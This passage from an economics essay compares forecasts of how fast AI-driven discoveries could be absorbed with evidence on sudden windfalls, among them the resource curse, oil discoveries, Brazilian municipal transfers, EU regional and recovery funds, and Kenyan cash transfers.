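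*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also arrives at a tenfold acceleration, using Amdahl's law and assuming that 90 percent of scientific work is routine and the other 10 percent must be done in sequence. The paper presents this as consistent with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years, but a tenfold limit allows ten years at best. Five years would require the sequential part to be only 5 percent. The paper assumes the 10 percent figure and doesn't measure it.

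MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the pessimists about institutions. Human thought, conversation and learning would not speed up with technology, and many institutions keep to rigid timetables. They compare the result to living through the twentieth century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A law that takes four years to draft and pass would come into force after technology had changed as much as it once did in forty years.

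### The case for decades of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take much longer. They separate inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to change how they work. The last is usually the slowest. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first put a motor where the steam engine had been and only later rebuilt the factory floor around many small ones. Where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, rules and caution slow adoption further. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and advises governments to improve resilience and promote the spread of AI.

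Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast conflicts less with MacAskill and Moorhouse's than it seems to, because laboratories could produce discoveries very quickly while hospitals and ministries take decades to use them. The backlog of unused discoveries would be largest in that case.

The inference from past technologies is the weaker part of the case. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation supports the objection, because a future where machines eventually do everything and one where some tasks always need people look the same in it for about 75 years. Slow adoption in the early years is therefore poor evidence about the later ones. AI can also help with its own adoption by drafting the new procedures and training the staff,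 while electric motors couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. The main question the historical comparison leaves open is how much this help shortens adoption.

### What forecasters expect

Informed people disagree widely in surveys about AI, although most of the questions concern what AI will be able to do, not when people will benefit. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April 20 to May 11, 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition was a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times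 the cost of human labor.

The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Someone who gave both of the median expert's answers would put the overall chance of such a system by 2050 at 40 percent (80 percent of 50 percent).

Institutions may have less time to prepare than a date of 2050 suggests, because AI could produce many discoveries in a few fields long before it could do every office job. The same experts gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's and a 35 percent chance that it would be greater. Experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier raised their estimates of the impact slightly, and superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much.

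The panel's short-term forecasts look somewhat cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the testing organization METR measured 3.1 hours at the same success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

A survey by Anthropic found a larger gap between the public and people who build AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 39 percent of American adults and 91 percent of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by then. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, gives the sample as 10,980 adults and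 1,334 staff, questioned in August 2026. The staff see new systems earlier than anyone else, but they also chose to work on AI and profit if it succeeds, so their confidence is hard to interpret.

The researchers then used Anthropic's own economic model to calculate the growth rates that the answers implied. According to the Korean summary, the median adult's beliefs implied American growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. The public's figure is close to the 6 percent that Jones and Tonetti get for 2030 by assuming that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Charles Jones is an author of both papers, which suggests that the gap comes more from different assumptions about AI than from a disagreement between schools of economics. Similarly, Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work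 also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

Anthropic has also published scenarios for the size of the American economy in January 2030, which Brown (2026) reported for Axios in *How AI might reshape the economy*. Without AI, output would be $33.6 trillion a year. The modest scenario adds 1.6 percent to that, the substantial one 8 percent and the extreme one 32 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI therefore adds more within four years than Jones and Tonetti calculated for perfectly automating half of all paid work. That would require tasks to substitute for each other more easily than they assumed, AI to reach well beyond desk work, or displaced workers to find productive jobs quickly. Other economists expect far less. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade,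 and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 points.

### What would make the arrival abrupt

AI could improve suddenly if it took over the research that improves AI, because each better system would help build the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that this could radically accelerate progress, but describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, this feedback loop keeps going if doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's performance, since each round of improvement is then bigger than the last. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles performance but the next improves it only 1.5-fold, the burst of progress soon fades. They think the odds of a self-sustaining loop are roughly even.

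This loop may have its own bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human researchers for the parts AI can't do, computing power for experiments, and data. How much each shortage would slow the loop again depends on how easily plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones. Forecasters in a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the chance of six years of AI progress happening in two at only 18 percent, even assuming that AI already outperformed people at month-long research projects. Surveys like this are very small, though. METR (2025) questioned 8 experts and 10 superforecasters for its own pilot.

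The benefits could also arrive abruptly without any jump in AI research, if a slow step suddenly became fast. The office with 150 arrivals a week and a backlog of 2,600 files would clear that backlog in about three weeks if new software let it handle 1,000 files a week. During those weeks, the institution that deals with the approved files next would receive 1,000 a week instead of its usual 100.

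AI could most easily speed up steps where most of the time is spent waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues found that ethics approval for research takes between 50 and 138 days on average, and that peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although a reviewer spends about six hours on a paper. Four of the seven experts who answered thought ethics approval could plausibly become a hundred times faster. Faster approval and review would not shorten the time that cells need to grow or that a patient needs to show a lasting response. That time can be saved only where a simulation can replace the experiment.

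Remedies take longer when the scarce input is experienced people. Catalini and colleagues propose simulated cases for juniors to practice on once AI has taken over the routine work, tools that let people see what AI systems have done, and insurance or liability rules that make sellers pay for errors. Most of these would have to be in place before the surge arrives, as Nigeria's new port should have been. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could help governments decide faster, but they also think some slow institutions will change only if people start reforming them early.

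Other steps are slow on purpose. Narayanan asks in his slides whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. If it comes partly from procedures, a court that let AI decide cases in minutes might lose the trust that makes people obey its rulings, even if the rulings were better. If a city gives residents six months to object to a new road, faster planners can't shorten that period without taking away time the residents were promised.

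## What comparisons between countries show about resource booms

Many economists believe that countries that export plenty of oil, copper or coffee grow more slowly on average than countries that don't, even though they can afford more machines, roads and schools. They call this the resource curse. Much of the statistical debate starts from Sachs and Warner's *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1997). They compared each country's exports of farm goods, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of GDP, with its growth over the next twenty years. They used regression, which estimates how closely two things are linked while holding others constant.

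In their simplest regression, which adjusted only for countries' starting income, countries with an export share 16 percentage points higher grew 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly. Over twenty years, that would leave a country's income about 26 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Their lowest estimate, 0.6 points a year, would leave it about 12 percent lower.

Sachs and Warner still found a link between resource wealth and slower growth after controlling for openness to trade, investment, the rule of law and changes in export prices. Dropping the 11 oil exporters from a sample of 71 countries hardly changed the estimate. The link also appeared both in the 1970s, when commodity prices rose, and in the 1980s, when they fell. Manufacturing and services grew more slowly in resource-rich countries too, so the slower growth wasn't only due to mines and oil fields running down.

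Sachs and Warner doubted that waste could fully explain slow growth in resource-rich countries. A government that squanders its oil money leaves people poorer than they could have been, but the rest of the economy can still grow at its usual pace. Sachs and Warner favored Dutch disease as the explanation, and found that manufactured exports grew more slowly where resource exports were large.

Their choice of countries affects the result. They left out Chad, Gabon, Guyana and Malaysia because a standard test showed that each had an outsized influence on the estimate. Excluding Malaysia is awkward because it was a counterexample, with very large resource exports and growth of about 4.5 percent a year. But eight slow-growing oil exporters, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, were left out for lack of data, and including them would probably have strengthened the result.

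### Dependence or abundance

Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of copper a year. One has a GDP of $200 billion, so its copper exports equal 5 percent of GDP. The other has a GDP of $25 billion, so its share is 40 percent. The second country's share is higher because its economy is smaller. Bad government may have kept investors away for decades, and may also keep growth slow. The Broker's *The resource curse hype* argues that countries with bad institutions attract little investment, grow slowly and stay dependent on commodities, and that this is not a paradox.

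Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008), in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, tested this by separating resource dependence, measured by exports, from resource abundance, measured by the estimated value of underground resources. They found that dependence had no significant effect on growth and that abundance had a positive one, and concluded that the curse might be a red herring.

Sachs and Warner had partly anticipated this objection. If bad policies explained both the dependence on resource exports and the slow growth, countries with those policies should already have been growing slowly in the 1960s. They therefore controlled for growth in the 1960s, and still found a link between resource exports and later growth. This check is reasonable, but it wouldn't account for countries whose policies got worse around 1970.

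The finding that abundance helps has not held up well. In *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010) showed that Brunnschweiler and Bulte had accidentally used income figures that included inflation. The measure of underground wealth was also flawed, because a country that pumped more oil appeared to have more oil in the ground. For many deposits, the World Bank had multiplied the current year's extraction profits by 18.3, assuming that every mine and oil field would last another twenty years.

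Brunnschweiler and Bulte's method of separating cause from effect had a further problem. Economists do this with an instrument, something that changes a country's resource exports and affects its growth only through them. One of the instruments Brunnschweiler and Bulte used was how open a country had been to trade in the 1950s, which could easily affect growth in other ways. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke instead used estimates of the minerals in the ground in 1970, and with that instrument they found neither a curse nor a blessing.

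They did find signs of harm through volatility, meaning large unexpected swings in growth from year to year. World prices for oil and metals fluctuate, and so does growth in countries that depend on exporting them. In their estimates, 7.5 points more dependence on minerals and fuels added 0.43 points to annual growth directly, but took away 0.7 points by making the economy less stable. The net effect was harmful in any country whose volatility exceeded 2.45 percent, which was true of 48 of their 68 countries. Bolivia and Norway both depended on these exports for about 15 percent of GDP, but only Bolivia was volatile enough for the net effect to be harmful. The cutoff is unreliable because the direct benefit was estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero. If that benefit were twice as large, the cutoff would double as well.

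Researchers have since pooled results from many studies. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, collected 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40 percent of papers found a negative effect, 40 percent found none and 20 percent found a positive one. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results, Havranek and colleagues found weak support for the curse. *The Paradox of Plenty*, which pools 1,419 estimates from 69 studies, finds a mild curse that affects only developing countries. The dispute over dependence continues with newer commodities. Viguié (2026), in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, compared countries that produce the minerals needed for the energy transition and found no robust effect on growth.

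So a country that receives a resource windfall shouldn't assume it will grow more slowly. But an average effect near zero can result from large gains in some countries and large losses in others. A government expecting a windfall would find it more useful to know what distinguishes the countries that gain from those that lose.

### Whether institutions decide the outcome

The best-known answer comes from Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, whose model of entrepreneurs choosing between producing and grabbing appeared earlier. That model has a useful implication about size. Let R be the resource money and P the profit that all the entrepreneurs could make if every one of them produced. Nobody finds it worthwhile to specialize in grabbing as long as a producer's share of the resource money, divided by a grabber's share, is at least

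R/(R + P).

In the earlier example, ten entrepreneurs could make 100 between them. If oil brings in 20, the institutions are good enough when a producer gets at least a sixth as much of the oil money as a grabber would. If oil brings in 50, a producer has to get at least a third as much. Courts and auditors that coped with a small windfall may therefore fail with a larger one.

To test the model, Mehlum and colleagues used Sachs and Warner's data for 87 countries, with growth from 1965 to 1990. They measured institutions with an index from 0 to 1, which averages scores for the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that the government will seize property or break contracts. They then let the effect of resource exports on growth depend on the index and estimated it as

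−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

For a country that scores 0.3, the formula gives −9.7, which means that annual growth is about 1 percentage point lower for each additional 10 percentage points of resource exports. The effect shrinks as institutions improve and disappears at a score of 0.93.

Only 15 of the 87 countries had institutions that good, and all of them were industrial countries such as Canada, Japan and Switzerland. That makes it hard to tell whether good institutions protected them or whether resources do less harm in countries that already make many other things. When Mehlum and colleagues left out Africa, the interaction between resources and institutions weakened and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

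The threshold depends heavily on what counts as a resource. Botswana, which Mehlum and colleagues present as a success of good institutions, scores 0.70, so their main formula predicts that its diamonds would slow its growth. But when they counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, the estimated threshold was about 0.60, below Botswana's score. The resource data are also from 1970, before the diamond boom, when resource exports were just 5 percent of Botswana's national income, so the regression treats a famous resource success as a country with few resources.

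Economists also disagree about whether the windfall itself damages institutions. Sachs and Warner found at most a weak effect, but Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003), in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, concluded that oil and minerals slow growth by making institutions worse. In a companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik point out that if this is right, badly governed countries suffer twice, because their institutions can't handle the money and the money then makes those institutions worse.

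### What happens after an oil discovery

Nigeria and Norway differ in so many ways that comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of oil. Studies of oil discoveries partly avoid this problem by comparing a country with itself before and after a find. Geology and government policy influence whether a country finds oil, but nobody can choose the year a giant field is discovered.

Arezki, Ramey and Sheng (2016), in *News Shocks in Open Economies*, studied discoveries of at least 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas. Between 1970 and 2012, 64 countries made such discoveries. Counting each year in which a country made at least one gives 371 cases. The median discovery was worth about 9 percent of a year's GDP. Production typically started four to six years later, so they could observe how countries behaved when they knew about a windfall but hadn't yet received it.

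They found that countries saved less and invested more as soon as the news was out, and borrowed from abroad to cover the difference. GDP dipped slightly at first, began to rise after about five years and peaked after about eight. The share of people in work fell a little and stayed lower for over ten years. Norway followed the same pattern, borrowing so heavily to develop its North Sea fields that its external deficit approached 15 percent of GDP in 1977.

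Borrowing against future oil is sensible if the oil arrives on time and sells at the expected price. In *Evidence for a Presource Curse?*, Cust and Mihalyi (2017) tested whether the expected growth occurs by comparing actual growth with the International Monetary Fund's five-year forecasts made shortly after discoveries between 1988 and 2010. Growth fell short of the forecast by an extra 0.83 percentage points a year after giant discoveries, and by an extra 1.77 points after the largest ones.

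Mozambique, for example, found a great deal of gas in 2009 and 2010, when its economy was growing by 6.5 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund forecast average growth of 7.8 percent for 2012 to 2016, but by the end of that period growth had fallen to 3.3 percent.

Growth can fall short of a forecast because the economy did badly or because the forecast was too high. Across all countries, Cust and Mihalyi found that actual growth hardly changed after a discovery, so much of the disappointment may have come from optimistic forecasts. The evidence of real damage is stronger for countries where few checks limited the head of government in 1980. Their growth fell short of forecasts by 1.35 percentage points a year, and actual growth dropped by about 0.8 points, although that drop was only marginally significant. Countries with stronger checks had no significant shortfall.

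The contrast between the two groups may depend on Cust and Mihalyi's decision to split countries at the middle of a seven-point scale. When they used the whole scale, the link between better institutions and smaller disappointments was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Their results are stronger evidence that people expect too much, too soon, from a discovery than that institutions determine how disappointed they are.

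A government can make the same mistake with any windfall it expects but has not yet received. If ministers borrow based on a forecast that AI will soon double growth, and hospitals and firms then take ten years to adapt, the government will be in debt well before the extra income comes in.

### What these comparisons cannot show

Nobody can observe how Nigeria would have developed without oil, so researchers need something to compare it with. Regressions use other countries, and discovery studies use the same country's past or a forecast. Each comparison can be wrong for different reasons. Sachs and Warner's *The curse of natural resources* reports little direct evidence that geography or climate explained its result, but researchers can only check the differences they have thought of and measured.

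The measure of institutions is also a problem because Sachs and Warner's rule-of-law score is for 1982, in the middle of the period whose growth it is supposed to help explain. A country that had grown well in the 1970s may have had better courts by 1982 because it could pay for them. In response, Mehlum and colleagues draw on work by other economists who used historical instruments for institutions. The pattern mostly held, but some results were no longer statistically significant in the smaller samples.

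Even a perfect estimate would measure only growth, which is one part of absorption. It would also combine the effects of congestion, theft and unlucky price changes, which call for different remedies. And a finance minister can do little with the finding that institutions matter, since nobody can raise a country's institutional score from 0.3 to 0.9 before the oil money arrives.

### Four countries

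All four countries below are in Mehlum and colleagues' data. The last column shows how much annual growth would change, according to their formula, if resource exports were 10 percentage points higher.

| Country | Resource exports in 1970 (% of national income) | Institutional quality | Growth per head, 1965–90 (% a year) | Estimated effect on growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 14 | 0.31 | 1.89 | −0.96 |
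| Guyana | 51 | 0.28 | −1.47 | −1.00 |
| Ireland | 15 | 0.83 | 3.37 | −0.16 |
| Norway | 10 | 0.96 | 3.05 | +0.04 |

These figures date from before the countries gained most of their present wealth. In 1970 Guyana sold bauxite, sugar and rice, Ireland sold mainly farm goods, and Norway hadn't yet begun to produce oil.

Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural resources curse or blessing*, reports that Nigeria's oil revenue per person rose from $33 in 1965 to $325 in 2000, while income per person stayed at around $1,100 after adjusting for local prices. The growth rate of 1.89 percent a year in the table seems to contradict this, since it would have made Nigerians about 60 percent richer by 1990. Either they lost all of that gain in the 1990s, or the two sets of statistics are inconsistent for the boom years. Marwah found that much of Nigeria's recorded construction never took place, which is a reason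 to doubt the statistics. Under either explanation, Nigerians had no lasting rise in income after 35 years of oil.

Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian blame this on waste and corruption rather than Dutch disease. That fits the cement armada, in which officials and contractors did the damage. Sachs and Warner argue that waste alone shouldn't slow growth, but corruption that spreads through a government can go on doing harm long after the money is gone. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian propose giving the oil revenue directly to the public. They expect corruption and inefficiency in the payments too, but think even a badly run scheme would be far better than leaving the money with the state.

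Norway avoided most of these failures. It still had the strains of a boom, including heavy borrowing in the 1970s, but it kept its public administration honest and later saved most of its oil income in a fund. Since 2017 its guideline has been to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, or about 680 billion kroner at the fund's size in June 2026. The fund's average return after inflation has been higher than 3 percent, so the fund should grow if the government follows the guideline.

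Guyana has had much less time to prepare. It began pumping oil in December 2019, and its economy grew by more than 40 percent in 2020 and by more than 60 percent in 2022. Guyanese people gained much less than the growth in GDP, because a large part of the output belongs to foreign oil companies. The country has only about 800,000 people, too few to build all the roads, hospitals and houses the government wanted at once, so contractors have brought in workers from abroad. Electricity also ran short, and in 2024 Guyana rented a floating power station. These are the shortages of non-traded goods that van der Ploeg and Venables modeled, and they would have appeared even if no money had been stolen.

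Ireland's windfall comes from corporation tax, which brought in less than €5 billion in 2014 and about €28 billion in 2024. In September 2024 the European Union's highest court also ruled that Apple owed Ireland about €13 billion in back taxes. Around ten companies, mostly American, pay more than half of the corporation tax. Much of this revenue could vanish if a few of them moved their profits elsewhere, so in 2024 Ireland set up two savings funds. The larger one is to receive 0.8 percent of GDP each year until 2035.

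Good institutions can protect a windfall from theft and still be slow to put it to use. Ireland has honest courts and more money than it planned for, but it still can't house everyone who wants to live there. In 2022 it was short of more than 200,000 homes, and the electricity grid around Dublin was so short of capacity that its operator had largely stopped accepting new data centers. More money can't quickly supply trained builders, planning decisions or connections to the water system.

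### Whether savings funds are the remedy

Norway had strong institutions before it had an oil fund, and those institutions are a large part of the reason that successive parliaments have left the money alone. Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, but it created the fund by law only in 1990, made the first deposit in 1996 and adopted its spending rule in 2001. The growth of 3.05 percent a year in the table, and probably the institutional score of 0.96 as well, came before the fund held any money. Governments with new oil often send officials to Oslo to learn how the fund works, but they may be studying the wrong part of Norway's success.

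Nigeria tried saving without them, and its oil savings were gone within three years. A rule written in law restrains a government only if somebody can enforce it, and a parliamentary majority can usually change it. Guyana's fund has a formula that limits each year's withdrawals. The government began spending from the fund in 2022, and in 2024 parliament changed the formula to allow more. Withdrawing more isn't necessarily a mistake, since a poor country can have better uses for money than foreign shares and bonds.

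Funds can still be useful. If van der Ploeg and Poelhekke are right that resources do much of their harm through volatility, a fund addresses that harm directly, because a government that spends a steady share of its savings doesn't have to cut budgets whenever the oil price falls. A fund also lets a country hold money back while it trains builders or enlarges a port. It does much less to prevent grabbing, and may even make grabbing easier by collecting the money in one place.

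Economists can't measure how much the fund itself helped Norway, because no otherwise identical country struck oil and saved none of the revenue. Venables (2016), in *Using natural resources for development*, finds that few developing economies have turned their resources into lasting growth, so there are also few successes to compare with Norway. Economists may learn more from Guyana, because it set up its fund before the first oil flowed and without Norway's long record of strong institutions. Guyana's hardest test will come when the oil price drops, or when production starts to decline and the government has to decide whether to spend less.

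## What natural and randomised experiments show about sudden money

Towns and households are easier to compare than countries because thousands of them share the same laws, and sometimes a rule or a lottery gives money to one but not to another that is nearly identical.

### Brazilian mayors

Petrobras, Brazil's national oil company, pays royalties to coastal municipalities based on where its offshore fields are, so geology determines which of them get large budgets. Offshore platforms hire few people and buy little in the nearest town, so the royalties are the main change there. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, found that municipalities with more oil had higher revenues and reported spending correspondingly more on public goods and services. But surveys and administrative records showed that welfare payments, infrastructure, public services and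 household incomes rose less than this spending should have allowed, if at all.

Theft may explain part of the gap. In an earlier version of the study, Caselli and Michaels (2009) found more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors in news reports and federal police data where oil output was very large. But allegations aren't convictions, and journalists and police may watch a rich town more closely. Ordinary waste of the kind Pritchett described could also explain some of the gap.

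*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) provides more direct evidence of corruption. Brazil's federal government shares part of its tax revenue among municipalities according to population, but the amounts rise in steps. A town that passes 10,189 people, for example, becomes entitled to a third more. Towns with 10,100 and 10,300 people are otherwise much alike, so comparing them shows what the extra money does, a method called regression discontinuity design. Some towns received an amount that didn't match their population, for example because the law had frozen their share after they lost residents to a new municipality. Brollo and colleagues therefore used the amount each town should have received to isolate the part of its transfer that came from the population rule.

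Their measure of corruption came from audits that were also assigned by chance. Since 2003 the federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. In a sample of 1,202 audited towns, all with fewer than about 51,000 people, auditors found some irregularity in 79 percent and a severe one, such as rigged bidding or overcharging, in 46 percent. Increasing a town's transfers by 10 percent raised the likelihood of any irregularity by 4.7 percentage points and of a severe one by 7.3.

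Brollo and colleagues argue that this happens because voters can see services but not theft. Suppose voters expect a competent mayor with a budget of 10 to deliver services worth 10. If the mayor steals 1, services fall to 9 and the mayor looks 10 percent less competent. With a budget of 20, the same theft makes the mayor look only 5 percent less competent, so it loses the mayor fewer votes. The audits allowed a test because the lottery decided whether voters saw a town's report before or after the next election. The results suggest that voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above a cutoff, as the explanation predicts.

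The money also affected who ran for office. Brollo and colleagues studied 2,877 elections in which the mayor sought another term. When transfers were 10 percent higher, the share of challengers with a college degree fell by 2.7 percentage points, from an average of 44 percent, and the mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points, from an average of 59 percent. In their model, educated people have more to lose if auditors catch them, so the opportunity to steal attracts them less. However, a degree is a crude measure of a politician's quality.

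Auditors found severe violations involving only about 2 percent of the funds they examined, although they surely miss some theft. Brollo and colleagues cite Litschig's finding that the same transfers in the 1980s increased spending on schools and improved literacy, so more money can do good even if it also leads to more theft. Since a town can stay in one population bracket for years, their own study measures the effect of a larger budget more than the effect of a sudden increase.

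### Is there a ceiling for European regions?

The European Union gives most of its regional aid to regions where GDP per head is below 75 percent of the EU average. In *Going NUTS*, Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2009) used this cutoff the way Brollo and colleagues used population. They found that the aid raised growth and that each euro added at most about €1.20 to the region's GDP.

Most regions did worse than that average. *Absorptive Capacity and the Growth and Investment Effects of Regional Transfers* (Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich, 2013) found that only about 30 percent of regions turned the aid into faster growth, and only 21 percent into more investment. These were the regions with enough educated workers and good enough institutions. In a VoxEU column, the three economists described good institutions as an absence of corruption and of weak administration. But the 75 percent rule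 determines only which regions get money, not which have skilled workers and honest officials, so the regions that used the money well may also have differed in other ways, as in the cross-country regressions.

*Too much of a good thing?* (Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich, 2010) looked for a ceiling by comparing regions that received different amounts of aid. Between 1994 and 1999, annual aid ranged from 0.002 percent of GDP in the German district of Coburg to about 29 percent in the poorest region, which was in Greece. Because most of these differences did not come from a rule or a lottery, the researchers matched regions with similar income, employment, population density and national voting power in the EU, then compared those that had received more aid with those that had received less. They found suitable matches for 1,693 of their 2,078 observations, each of which covered one region in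 one funding period between 1994 and 2006.

Growth rose with aid, but each increase in aid added less than the last. Once aid passed 1.3 percent of a region's GDP a year, Becker and colleagues could no longer rule out that further aid added nothing. About 18 percent of recipients got more than that. Under a stricter test, which required each extra euro of aid to add at least a euro to GDP, the limit was 0.4 percent, and 36 percent of recipients exceeded it. As Bourguignon and Sundberg argued about foreign aid, the limit depends on the return someone is willing to accept. Becker and colleagues found no minimum amount that a region needed before aid began to work.

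The best estimate of growth kept rising when aid exceeded 1.3 percent, but it became too uncertain to exclude zero, so the result doesn't show that aid stops working at that point. With more data, the limit might have come out higher. If a government sent extra money to regions where it expected factories to close, matching wouldn't correct for that, and the aid would look less effective than it was. A funding period lasts six or seven years, which may also be too short for the benefits of a new railway to appear.

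Renzio's range for foreign aid, 15 to 45 percent of national income, is more than ten times as high as either of the European limits. But his range is for the point where more aid does harm, while the European limits are for the point where more aid stops clearly helping. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular ceiling.

Becker and colleagues calculated that capping aid at 1.3 percent would have freed about €64 billion over the two funding periods. Giving this money to the quarter of regions that received least would have raised their annual growth by 1.12 percentage points in the first period and 0.76 in the second. Most of those regions presumably received little because they were already well off, so the EU as a whole might have grown faster while doing less for the places the aid was meant to help.

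### The EU's recovery fund

In February 2021 the EU created a much larger windfall, the Recovery and Resilience Facility, to help its members recover from the pandemic. The fund pays countries when they reach agreed milestones and targets, such as passing a reform or renovating a number of homes. Because every member could take part, researchers have no comparison group and cannot measure the fund's effect as Becker and colleagues measured that of regional aid. The fund does provide an unusually detailed record of how governments spend under a deadline.

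With the EU's recovery fund, fourteen member states were due to receive at least twice as much EU money between 2021 and 2027 as in the previous seven years. Greece's recovery grants came to 9.5 percent of its 2019 GDP, or about 1.6 percent a year if spread over six years. Its ordinary regional funds added about 1.2 percent a year. The total is about twice the 1.3 percent limit, though that limit was estimated for small regions and may not apply to a whole country.

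*Absorption of funds from the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (European Court of Auditors, 2024) found that countries submitted 56 percent of their first payment requests on time, 27 percent of their second and less than 10 percent of their third. By the end of 2023 the European Commission, which runs the fund, had paid out €213 billion, more than a quarter of it as advances. The auditors counted money as absorbed once the Commission had paid it to a government, which is closer to receiving a windfall than to absorbing one. In October 2023 only about half the money had reached the firms, households and public bodies that were to use it.

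When the auditors asked national officials what had caused the delays, 81 percent mentioned outside events such as inflation and shortages, and 77 percent said they had underestimated how long projects would take. Just over half mentioned public procurement, the rules for awarding government contracts. Only 23 percent mentioned a lack of administrative capacity, but these officials were in effect judging their own governments. Fifty-seven percent thought it would be hard in the years ahead to absorb the recovery money on top of other EU funds.

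The auditors' examples show how the delays arose. Before Romania could formally apply for approval to subsidize battery and solar panel factories, it spent seven months discussing the subsidy with the Commission. It then received fewer bids because firms weren't sure the scheme would go ahead. In Spain, high material prices reduced demand for home renovations, so the government cut its target from 510,000 homes to 410,000. The auditors link the inflation mainly to the war in Ukraine. The fund may also have pushed up prices, as in van der Ploeg and Venables's model, because many countries were paying for building work at the same time.

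Much of the Commission's work then came at the end. Countries had to meet their targets by August 31, 2026, and submit their last requests by September 30. The Commission received 21 final requests worth €105.4 billion in September alone, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €573b recovery fund nears completion as final requests submitted* (2026). That was almost a fifth of the fund. The European Commission's *Recovery and Resilience Facility Annual Report 2026* (2026) states that by early October the Commission had paid out €450 billion, or 79 percent of the fund, and was still assessing requests worth €123 billion. The Commission has until December 31 to pay.

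So the money will probably reach governments nearly in full, but some of it will buy less than they first promised. Tony Murphy, the president of the Court of Auditors, warned against adjusting targets to match actual progress so that payments can go ahead. If the EU pays the same amount for fewer results, he said, it gets less value for money (quoted in Apelblat, *The devil in the details*, 2026). The Commission only partly approved Croatia's last request because the country had missed three of 153 conditions, two of which concerned a self-driving taxi service (The Brussels Times, *EU offers €2.67b to Croatia but questions linger over unmet milestones*, 2026).

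A fixed deadline makes governments choose between projects they can finish in time and projects they need. Italy dropped an investment in offshore power because it couldn't get permits in time, and Romania gave up a distribution network for renewable gases, though both projects might have been worth waiting for if there had been no deadline.

### Households and villages

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest randomised trial of a local windfall, which took place in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, enough to cover about nine months of a typical family's spending. A lottery decided which of 653 villages would receive money, and every household with a thatched roof in those villages qualified. The researchers also varied how much money reached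 each area by including two thirds of the villages in some neighbouring groups and one third in others. In the peak year, the transfers equalled more than 15 percent of local economic output.

About a year and a half later, recipients were spending roughly 12 percent more than similar households in places that had received less money. Nearby households that had received no money were spending about 13 percent more. Recipients had bought more from local shops and workers, who then had more to spend. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar given raised local output by about $2.50, though the estimate is imprecise. If they had compared recipients only with their neighbors, they would have found almost no effect on spending.

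Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when payments were at their highest. Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had spare capacity. The owner of a grain mill who spends half the day waiting for customers can serve more of them without buying another mill. Goods could also come in from nearby towns. In van der Ploeg and Venables's model, by contrast, a government wants power stations and teachers that the country can't quickly supply. Whether a windfall causes inflation therefore depends on its size, what people buy with it, and how much capacity is idle.

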